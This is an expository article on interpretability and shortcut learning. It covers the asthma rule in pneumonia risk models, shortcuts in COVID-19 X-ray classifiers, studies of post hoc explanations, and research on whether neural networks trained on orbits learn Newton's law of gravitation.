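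The two groups agree more than their slogans suggest. Vinuesa and colleagues also want to build known physics, such as the conservation of energy, into networks and to prefer models with few terms. Posner and colleagues allow that larger predictive models might develop explanatory structure without any special design. They disagree mainly about how much of this structure existing models already contain, which researchers can check. Posner and colleagues suggest testing models on problems where people already know the variables and mechanisms, so that they can compare what a model has recovered with the right answer.

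## Hospital models that relied on the wrong correlations

Doctors already know a lot about what makes people ill, so researchers can often check what a medical model has learned against that knowledge. In two well-known cases, models that scored well on held-out patients relied on correlations that would have misled doctors. Researchers found the first problem by reading a simple model, and the second by examining a neural network and altering its input images.

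### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one data set they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each input a weight and adds up the results.

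The project also tried a program that learned readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher than average. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home some of the patients who most needed care, and the rule would then have stopped being true.

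The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they worried about other patterns they couldn't detect. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy protects people from pneumonia. So the project chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could fix that by changing a single weight.

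### A model made of curves

About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets with a newer kind of readable model, a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. It has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

where p is the patient's probability of dying and the left-hand side is the log odds, a way of writing a probability so that separate influences can be added together. β₀ sets the average risk. Each f_j is a curve that depends on one input, such as age, and each f_ij depends on two, such as age and cancer. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs.

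Anyone can calculate a prediction by hand. About 11% of the patients in the data died, so β₀ is about −2.1. The age curve's value is −0.27 for patients under 50 and +0.35 at age 86. If all the other curves are at zero, a patient under 50 has log odds of death of −2.37, a risk of about 8.5%, and an 86-year-old has log odds of −1.75, a risk of about 15%.

The data covered 14,199 patients, with 46 inputs for each. The program fitted one curve for each input and then added terms for the ten most useful of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs. Its AUROC on held-out patients was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two opaque methods based on many decision trees.

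Doctors can look at the terms one by one. Asthma has only two possible values, so its curve is just two points. The point for patients with asthma was below zero, which lowered their predicted risk. This was the same rule that the program in the 1990s had found, and doctors could see it directly. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, which looked suspicious. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The researchers on the original project had not noticed either pattern.

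The heart rate curve revealed a different problem. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and when the researchers checked, they found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently treated these rates as normal and entered them as zero.

### Why the data could not correct the rule

Removing the asthma rule is easy. Every curve averages zero across the training patients, so deleting the asthma curve doesn't shift the average prediction. An editor can also redraw the curve so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

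Recognizing that the asthma rule should be deleted is harder, because it requires knowing how hospitals treat asthmatics. The 46 inputs cover medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays, but not whether the patient went to intensive care. More patients from the same hospitals would only have made the rule look more certain. The rule would also have improved predictions for held-out patients, since they had received the same treatment, so deleting it probably makes the model's test score slightly worse.

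The data cannot supply the correct value for the asthma term. Setting it to zero treats asthma as harmless, which is still wrong for a patient the hospital might send home. To measure the real effect, researchers would need asthmatic patients who had pneumonia and got no special care, and withholding that care would be unethical. So a doctor has to choose the value by judgement.

The curve for age is harder to judge than the one for asthma. The risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may be related to retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the second may come from doctors treating the very old differently, or may be an artifact of the fit. They warn that the model is based entirely on correlation, and that its curves would change if someone added or removed inputs and retrained it.

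### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020 many research groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee noticed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) that many of these groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. In such data, which they call worst-case confounded, anything that distinguishes the sources also distinguishes the sick from the healthy.

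To study the effect, they trained networks in the same way on two data sets.

- Dataset I had 408 positive images, which other researchers had collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital.
- Dataset II had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from the same region of Spain. The positives came from several hospitals and the negatives from one, and from different periods.

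DeGrave and colleagues report that networks trained on Dataset I had an average AUROC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources, but only 0.76 on Dataset II. Since guessing gives 0.5, the networks lost about half their advantage over guessing. The researchers expected Dataset II to be safer because its images came from one region, but networks trained on it did slightly worse: their AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.70.

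The researchers also considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models had the same problem, so the network's size didn't cause it. People tend to publish striking cases, so the positive images in Dataset I may have shown more visible disease, but the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

The researchers then used attribution maps to see which parts of the images mattered to the predictions. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on published images, or the edges of the picture.

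As a second check, the researchers trained another pair of networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but they also often changed the side markers and the brightness of the borders. The original classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so the alterations must have included most of what the classifiers used.

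Finally, the researchers edited images by hand. In one example, they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50% (log odds of −13.86 to −0.01). The probability for the positive image fell only from 99.995% to about 98.8%, so the network also used other features. Swapping random patches of the same size, 1,000 in all, nearly always had a much smaller effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

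Even the outside score of 0.76 may overstate how well the networks detect COVID-19. A network can recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-rays passed through the body from front to back, equally well in images from new hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 in both data sets, a network that uses it will score well on the outside test without detecting any disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

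The practical harm was probably small. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Still, a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable radiology models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names such shortcuts as a major reason.

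Better data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to separate positive from negative images by sharpness or contrast alone. They succeeded on COVIDx, an early public collection that computer scientists assembled, but not on three collections that medical professionals assembled.

### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

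DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to suspect the data before they looked at any attribution maps, but a hospital that buys a finished model may not suspect a problem. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help when the user has no such suspicion, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

The researchers planted false cues in training images so that they would know the right answer. In one experiment, they trained networks to estimate the age of a child's bones from hand X-rays, and added a hospital tag to every image of a child who had not reached puberty. They also used stripes and a blurred background as cues, and repeated the work with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding that cue to other images made the network assign more than 85% of them to the class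 paired with it. Networks that scored below 10% on this test for every cue served as normal models.

The researchers tested three kinds of explanation: attribution maps, lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction, and concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has named.

They compared the attribution maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. For bone-age networks that relied on the tag, four mapping methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. But the maps for normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a user could easily conclude that a sound model depended on the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

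A user who doesn't know about the tag may only have images without it, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image. For such images, three of the four methods produced only weakly similar maps for the two kinds of network, with scores of 0.35 to 0.39. But a hospital normally has just one model, so it can't make this comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants saw a dog-breed classifier's output, with or without an explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some participants about possible false cues. These are the median ratings.

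| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw an explanation rated the faulty model 3, and those who saw none rated it 4, so explanations made people somewhat more doubtful but not enough to reject the model. People who saw influential training images were as doubtful about the normal model as about the faulty one. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rated the faulty model below the middle of the scale. Concept scores can only help check a problem people already suspect, because someone has to name the concept in advance.

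The study covered only image classifiers, and its participants judged dog breeds, so radiologists might do better with X-rays. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown false cues. *Mask of Truth*, a later study of medical images, notes that a network that detects glaucoma in photographs of the eye may use the correct region but the wrong feature of it, a mistake that an attribution map would not reveal.

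### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that hospitals and courts should use models that people can read instead of trying to explain black boxes. She argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and people using it can't tell which cases are wrong.

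An explanation can also match a model's predictions without describing how the model makes them. Suppose a model predicts whether people will be arrested again from their age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the American data, so a second model that uses race could predict the first one's output fairly well. The second model would attribute predictions to race, which the first model never used. Attribution maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, the map of the evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence that the same picture shows a flute.

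Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data in which each input has a clear meaning, like a blood test or an age. Developers usually use this supposed trade-off to defend black boxes. Rudin gives the example of a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Being able to read the models helped much more, because the team could find errors in the data, correct them and train again. In the Quanta Magazine interview *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*, Rudin recalls that engineers at the power company objected when they saw that a model depended on the number of neutral cables. They were right to object, because that dependence came from a flaw in the database.

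The pneumonia study partly supports Rudin. On the patients that Caruana and colleagues used, the neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 in AUROC, and the additive model nearly closed that gap. Caruana and colleagues did not report a result for the data set on which the networks had led by 0.09. In a second study, on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the additive model had an AUROC of 0.7833, and the best opaque method had 0.7835. But the additive model had more than 4,000 terms, so a doctor could check the few that mattered most for a given patient but hardly all of them.

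Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. For mammograms, Rudin's group built networks that compare part of a new image with part of an image from their training data, much as a doctor might recall an earlier patient. Rudin reports no loss of accuracy on standard computer vision tests, but says these models are much harder to train.

### A readable correlation is still a correlation

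A readable model can still be wrong about the world. The asthma rule was readable, and so was the bank's rule in Habaraduwa's example about 14 months at an address. Rudin accepts this distinction and uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, as opposed to how the world works. A readable model does let people who may know better check every rule. Doctors spotted the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. If nobody had known how hospitals treat asthmatics, people might have mistaken the rule for a discovery.

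*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) takes a more ambitious version of Rudin's position, claiming that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. It defines interpretability relative to a particular user and sets three conditions.

- The model must use concepts in the same sense as the user. If enlarging an apple makes it bigger for the user, the model's score for size must rise too.
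- The model's output must depend only on those concepts. If it calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background must not change the answer.
- The model must combine the concepts in ways the user can follow, which rules out a formula with a thousand conditions.

Developers can add these conditions to the training objective as penalties, or build them into the network so that it always meets them. Barbiero and colleagues built language models that meet the conditions and perform as well as equivalent opaque models. Their result extends the case against the trade-off from tables of patient data to language models, which many people thought had to be opaque.

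The second condition would exclude some of the faults in the X-ray networks, because a classifier whose only concepts were signs of lung disease could not respond to a side marker. But the conditions would not exclude the asthma rule. "Asthma" has the same meaning in the additive model as it does for doctors, the prediction depends only on inputs that doctors understand, and the curves are easy to add up. So even if making a model interpretable does not reduce its accuracy, someone still has to check its rules against medical knowledge.

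### Shortcuts in medical imaging in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now call cues like the side marker shortcuts, and they are still finding them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists cases in chest X-rays, mammograms, photographs of the retina and brain scans, and notes that people can't see some of the cues. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) reports that shortcuts can come from scanners, imaging procedures, hospital routines or an uneven mix of patients. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) still describes the problem as open. These studies cover particular models and data sets, so they don't show what share of medical models is affected.

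*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test on chest X-rays. The researchers built a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray and leaves the rest of the patient's anatomy largely unchanged. Two radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic. The researchers then added one disease at a time to images of healthy chests and checked whether the models' scores for other diseases changed.

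The scores for other diseases changed in every model tested, including two foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Even in the foundation model that relied least on such shortcuts, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of these changes may be legitimate. When used to add fluid in the lungs, the tool also enlarged the heart in 92% of cases, and a model's scores should reflect that.

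Retraining on a mixture of real and edited images reduced the problem. Compared with a model trained on the same real images alone, the retrained model had an AUROC 3 to 19% higher on the two collections used for internal tests, and 1 to 11% higher for five of six diseases in outside tests. However, it tended to miss a disease when another was present, probably because each edited image had only one disease added. Models trained on much larger collections still did better on images from outside hospitals.

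Like the asthma rule, the chest-drain shortcut arises because the data reflect treatment that patients have already received. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a network that recognises drains will find patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.940 in images with drains but only 0.770 in images without. The researchers examined MedCLIP, a newer model trained on medical images and reports, by attaching linear probes to 17 points in its image network. The gap was much smaller, 0.840 against 0.812, but in the later layers the probes' confidence rose more for images with drains, which the researchers take as a sign of a shortcut.

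Their data were unreliable, though. Of five images they inspected by eye, three showed a drain but were labelled "no drain". Another collection of chest X-rays included a picture of a skull.

No single method detects shortcuts reliably enough. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 methods on artificial data with shortcuts of controlled strength. Three of the methods flagged a shortcut every time, even when there was none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed the false alarms but would have missed the weakest shortcut, which only five methods flagged. On real chest X-rays, the methods found traces of patients' sex, age and race in the internal activity of every model tested, though the models may not use this information for diagnosis.

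Editing images gives stronger evidence because the researcher changes one thing and sees whether the prediction changes. But someone usually has to choose what to edit, and the other methods also start from a list of suspected factors, such as sex, age or drains. The image-altering networks that DeGrave and colleagues used are a partial exception, since they changed whatever separated the positive images from the negative ones. Someone who knew about X-rays still had to decide which changes were signs of disease.

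Developers can also prevent some shortcuts before training. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that DeGrave and Janizek recommend having every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images. This would have broken the link between an image's source and the diagnosis, even if nobody had noticed the markers. It would not stop a model from relying on chest drains, which appear alongside collapsed lungs at any hospital that treats the condition.

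## Planetary orbits and the search for Newton's law inside a network

Doctors could check the pneumonia and X-ray models against medical knowledge, but that knowledge has gaps. Physicists have a theory of planetary motion that is very nearly exact and fits on one line. Several groups have therefore used orbits to test whether a network that predicts well has also learned that theory.

There are two theories to look for. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler worked out from observations of Mars that a planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and that the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Later in the century Isaac Newton proposed that any two bodies attract each other with the force

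$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is the gravitational constant. Together with Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, this formula implies Kepler's ellipses. It also covers tides, cannonballs and flights to the moon, which Kepler's laws do not. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), the Harvard researcher Keyon Vafa says that both men's models worked about equally well on orbits, but that Newton's ideas could "generalize to new tasks".

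### A network with a place for force

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They took the positions from a NASA service at half-hour intervals and used 30 years of data for training and another three for testing. NASA computes these positions by fitting gravitational theory to observations, so the data were cleaner than the observations themselves and already agreed with the law the researchers hoped to recover.

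The model is a graph network, which represents each body as a point and each pair as a link between two points. It predicts the bodies' accelerations in four steps.

1. For each of the 465 pairs, a small neural network takes the displacement between the two bodies, along with one adjustable number for each body, and produces an arrow with a length and a direction.
2. The program assigns this arrow to one body and the reversed arrow to the other.
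3. It adds up all the arrows at each body.
4. It divides the total by the body's adjustable number, which gives the predicted acceleration.

Training adjusts the small network and the bodies' numbers together until the predicted accelerations match the real ones. Step 2 is Newton's third law, that every force has an equal and opposite reaction, and step 4 is the second law, so the arrow has to act as a force and the number as a mass. The researchers also supplied two symmetries. They gave the network only relative positions, so its predictions could not depend on where the solar system is in space, and they rotated the data at random during training to discourage dependence on direction. The network still had to learn how the force varies with distance and mass.

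It predicted accelerations with an error of about 0.2%. When the researchers used it to trace whole orbits, the paths stayed close to the real ones for several months and then drifted away as small errors built up.

### Searching for a short formula

Lemos and colleagues then applied symbolic regression to the small network that produced the arrows. They gave 500 examples of the network's inputs and outputs to a program called PySR and let it add, subtract, multiply and divide the inputs. Programs of this kind build many formulas, keep the ones that fit best, change or combine parts of them and try again. They can't try every formula, because even ten symbols can form ten trillion strings of 13 symbols, although most of them make no sense as formulas. For the same reason, the researchers trained a network first, since searching for a formula directly in the solar system data would have taken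 orders of magnitude longer.

A program that looked only for the best fit would keep making its formulas longer, because an extra term nearly always reduces the error a little. PySR therefore scores each formula by how much it reduces the error per added symbol, compared with the next shorter candidate. Suppose the best formula with 9 symbols has an error of 0.50, the best with 13 has 0.01 and the best with 17 has 0.0099. Going from 9 to 13 symbols reduces the error by about 0.12 per added symbol, while going from 13 to 17 reduces it by only 0.000025. The formula with 13 symbols gets the highest score, although the one with 17 fits slightly better.

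The highest score among more than 100 million formulas went to

$$\vec{F} = -\frac{G M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\vec{r}$$

This is Newton's law with directions included. The arrow $\vec{r}$ has length r, so multiplying by it and dividing by r³ leaves a force that falls off as 1/r².

The formula traced the orbits more accurately than the network it came from, and people can apply it at distances far outside the solar system, where the network was not trained. When the researchers replaced the small network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from about 9.1% to 1.6%. Most of the poor estimates were for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Venus, which has no moons. A body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration, so it can be inferred only from the body's effect on others.

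This is a real success for extracting a theory from a network, but the researchers started with two of Newton's laws of motion and designed the network so that one part of it could only represent a force. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the result depended on these choices, and argue that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions. They regard PySR's formulas as candidates for scientists to test.

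Even Kepler's ellipse is hard to recover without help. In *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023), Khoo, Rajiv and colleagues gave another symbolic regression program the positions of Mars and the sun as seen from the Earth in 1601 and 1602. Kepler had needed to shift his viewpoint from the Earth to the sun and from three dimensions to a flat orbit, and the researchers had to give the program the ability to make such shifts. Once it could compare viewpoints, seven of the nine best formulas in ordinary x, y and z coordinates were centred on the sun. One gave the distance of Mars from the sun as √(x² + 1.178y²), which Khoo and colleagues consider similar in form to an ellipse. But Pythagoras's theorem gives almost the same formula for a flat orbit of any shape tilted like that of Mars, so the formula is better evidence that the program found that the orbit is flat than that it found the ellipse.

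### Ten million solar systems

Most networks have no component designed to represent a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained one such network, a transformer with 109 million parameters. Transformers, the general-purpose design behind most language models, predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. The training data were 10 million sequences, each listing the positions of a star and its planets in a different simulated solar system at regular intervals.

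A language model chooses its next word from a fixed vocabulary, and the researchers treated positions the same way. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering 100 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun), each bin about 0.014 AU wide. The transformer predicted which bin each planet would be in next.

The transformer did this extremely well on solar systems it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When the transformer continued an orbit for 100 steps using its own predictions, its mean squared error was still about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had stopped.

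### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues used a test called the inductive bias probe to find out whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics. Without looking inside the model, they studied how it learned new tasks from a few examples. They reasoned that a learner's inductive bias shows in how it generalizes from limited data. A physicist who sees a few data points about a planet, for example, will generalize using functions of its mass, position and velocity.

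1. The researchers choose a theory and list the quantities that determine what happens next according to it. In Newtonian mechanics these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the state.
2. They invent a task whose answers depend only on the state, such as 0.3 times a planet's position plus 1.2 times its velocity, and produce 100 examples with answers.
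3. They fine-tune a copy of the transformer on these examples, which means training it a little further on the new task.
4. They run the copy on other orbits, for which it has had no answers.
5. They repeat this with 100 different tasks, each time starting from the original transformer.
6. They compare the orbits in pairs. If the transformer has a Newtonian bias, two orbits in nearly the same state should get nearly the same answer from each copy, and orbits in very different states should usually get different answers.

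The probe compares the copies with an "oracle", a simple model that learns the same tasks but receives the true state as its input. It does not score whether the answers are correct, because 100 examples leave many reasonable answers for other inputs. The more closely the transformer's pattern of similar and different answers matches the oracle's, the stronger its bias towards the theory.

The match was poor. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

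The same researchers also tested networks trained on moves from the board game Othello. These networks nearly always proposed legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the arrangement of pieces on the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The network had been trained only to produce legal moves, and it had learned about as much of the board as it needed to do that. Something similar may have happened with the orbits, since a network can predict positions without representing masses or forces.

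### Five force laws from one transformer

Vafa and colleagues also tested directly whether the transformer had learned gravity. They fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet of our solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the points. The force vectors it predicted for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They took five random samples of its predictions, called each sample a galaxy, and used PySR to look for a formula in each.

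| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

All five equations are different, and none is Newton's law. Three do not include the distance. When the researchers applied the same procedure to an oracle that received the true state, PySR found Newton's law in all five samples, so the procedure can find the law when the predictions follow it.

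Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it built a different law for each sample. A more cautious reading is that it had no force law at all. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions are bad enough, that formula depends mostly on which points were sampled.

The comparison with the oracle is also not quite fair, because the oracle received the masses and the transformer had to infer them. As the work on the real solar system showed, a light planet's orbit hardly depends on its mass, and these simulations left out the pull of the planets on one another. The transformer therefore could not infer the planet's mass, which the force depends on, from positions alone. The researchers reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies of similar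 mass, where both bodies visibly move and the masses can be inferred from their motion. PySR then returned m₁/exp(r), which is still wrong, so missing information is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

In a smaller test, three large language models from mid-2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the positions in five solar systems, with the force at 10 of the 450 points in each, and had to predict the force at the rest. Newton's law was certainly in their training text, but most of their predictions were poor. However, the prompt did not label the numbers as forces, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

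### Three changes to the transformer

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford reported in *From Kepler to Newton* that a transformer could learn something much closer to Newton's law. They made three changes, each of which altered the network's inductive bias.

The first was to use continuous coordinates instead of bins. A transformer represents each bin by a list of numbers that starts out random, so two neighbouring bins are initially as unrelated as two at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the transformer that Vafa's group had published and found that a linear probe could read a bin's coordinate from its list of numbers with an R² of only about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using the probe's readings, it appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

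They consider this map too poor for calculating distances, and therefore forces. But the transformer predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have held more accurate information about them than the linear probe could extract. In smaller experiments on a point moving back and forth along a line, they also measured how the map's quality depends on the number of bins and the amount of data. By their formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

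The Stanford group's second change was to add random errors, or noise, to the past positions during training. Vafa's group had tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. With continuous coordinates, small errors grow because each prediction becomes an input for the next, and the Stanford group's first network often predicted that planets would fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. Training with noise taught the network to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data the Stanford group tried.

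These two changes did not produce Newton's law. The third change shortened the network's memory from 100 past positions to 2. The researchers trained linear probes on the network's internal activity to read either the force or the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse.

| Positions in memory | R² for reading the force | R² for reading the ellipse | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | worse |
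| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | better |

Liu and colleagues could read the force almost perfectly from a network with a short memory, and the ellipse almost perfectly from one with a long memory. They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. At memory lengths in between, the network became steadily more Keplerian as the memory grew.

### Why two positions are enough

Suppose a program knows a planet's previous position and its current one. If no force acted, the planet would cover the same distance in the same direction again, and its next position would be twice the current position minus the previous one. A force adds an acceleration, which shifts the next position by approximately the acceleration times the square of the time step:

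$$\text{next} \approx 2 \times \text{current} - \text{previous} + \text{acceleration} \times \Delta t^2$$

The Stanford group used units in which G times the mass of the sun, written GM, is 1, and a time step Δt of 0.2. Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1. Its speed is also 1, so it moves through an angle of 0.2 radians at each step. If it is now at (1, 0), its previous position was (0.9801, −0.1987). Its acceleration is GM/r² = 1, directed towards the sun, which is (−1, 0). The formula gives

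- x = 2 × 1 − 0.9801 − 1 × 0.04 = 0.9799
- y = 2 × 0 + 0.1987 + 0 = 0.1987

The true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987), so the prediction is off by about 0.0001. Without the force, the predicted x would have been 1.0199, an error about 300 times as large. To predict well from two positions, a network therefore has to compute the acceleration or something equivalent to it. It doesn't need earlier positions if those two are exact.

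If the remembered coordinates are not exact, a longer memory helps. Suppose each has a random error of about 0.01. Doubling one and subtracting the other gives a typical error of 0.01 × √5, or about 0.022, which is more than half of the force's contribution of 0.04. A network that fits an ellipse through 100 positions can average out most of these errors. Liu and colleagues attribute the Keplerian network's better long-range predictions to this robustness to noise.

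The network that had learned ellipses predicted more accurately than the one that had learned forces, so a developer who compared them by prediction error would have discarded the network with the more general theory. This example shows more clearly than Galileo's falling objects how selecting for accuracy can select against the more general theory, because here both theories are correct for the data.

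### Probes for quantities people already know

The Stanford result also depended on the researchers already knowing the answer. They shortened the network's memory to two positions because they knew Newton's law needs exactly two. They reasonably describe this as a simple, general assumption that the future depends on the recent past, but someone studying an unknown system would not know whether to choose 2, 5 or 50 positions. They then trained probes to read the force because they knew force was the quantity to look for. Liu and colleagues accept this limitation and note that their network does not output an equation. They suggest adding a second program to search the network's activity for simple laws.

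"Newtonian" also means less here than it did for the graph network, because GM was 1 in every simulated system. The planet's acceleration depended only on its position, so the network had no masses to infer and no reason to learn how mass affects the force. Of the two groups that studied transformers, Vafa's tested whether a network used Newtonian quantities when learning a new task, and the Stanford group tested whether a probe could read the force. Both could be right about the same network, because a probe can read a quantity that the network doesn't use.

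Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, shows that readability can be misleading. Bao trained networks on video of a frictionless pendulum and searched their internal activity for a quantity that stayed constant during each swing, as energy does. In three trained networks, the quantity's correlation with the true energy was 0.967 to 0.975. But the same search in six untrained networks with random parameters gave correlations as high as 0.908. Given this result, the R² of about 0.9 for the less readable theory in each Stanford network might mean very little.

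Bao then tested whether the trained networks' predictions depended on this quantity. The quantity drifted as the networks predicted further ahead, so Bao pushed it back towards its starting value at each step. This reduced the prediction error by 2.9 to 3.5%, whereas forcing randomly chosen quantities to stay constant usually made the predictions much worse. This is some evidence that the networks used the quantity, but the gain is small, and in one of the three networks some of the random corrections worked better than correcting this quantity.

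### Is an ellipse an explanation?

Whether the long-memory network failed depends on whether its Keplerian model counts as a valid model of the world. *From Kepler to Newton* contrasts a "curve-fitter" with a "physicist" and puts the Keplerian network in the first group. In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, the paper's lead author, Liu, is more generous, arguing that the network does have a valid model of the world and that such models are not unique. People, for example, can predict the path of a ball without solving Newton's equations. If developers want a network to learn Newton's laws in particular, Liu suggests training it on more varied tasks, including chaotic motion, which can't be predicted by continuing an ellipse.

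Kepler rejected the idea that his laws were mere devices for calculation and called his work "celestial physics", according to *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026). The philosophical paper *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also treats his account as more than a fitted curve. Seen from the Earth, Mars sometimes appears to stop and move backwards against the stars. A program could fit a curve to those movements directly, but Kepler's account derives them from the motion of Earth and Mars around the sun. The paper adds that a program that derives them this way needs assumptions that already contain some of Kepler's insight, such as a central sun and orbits of a certain family of shapes.

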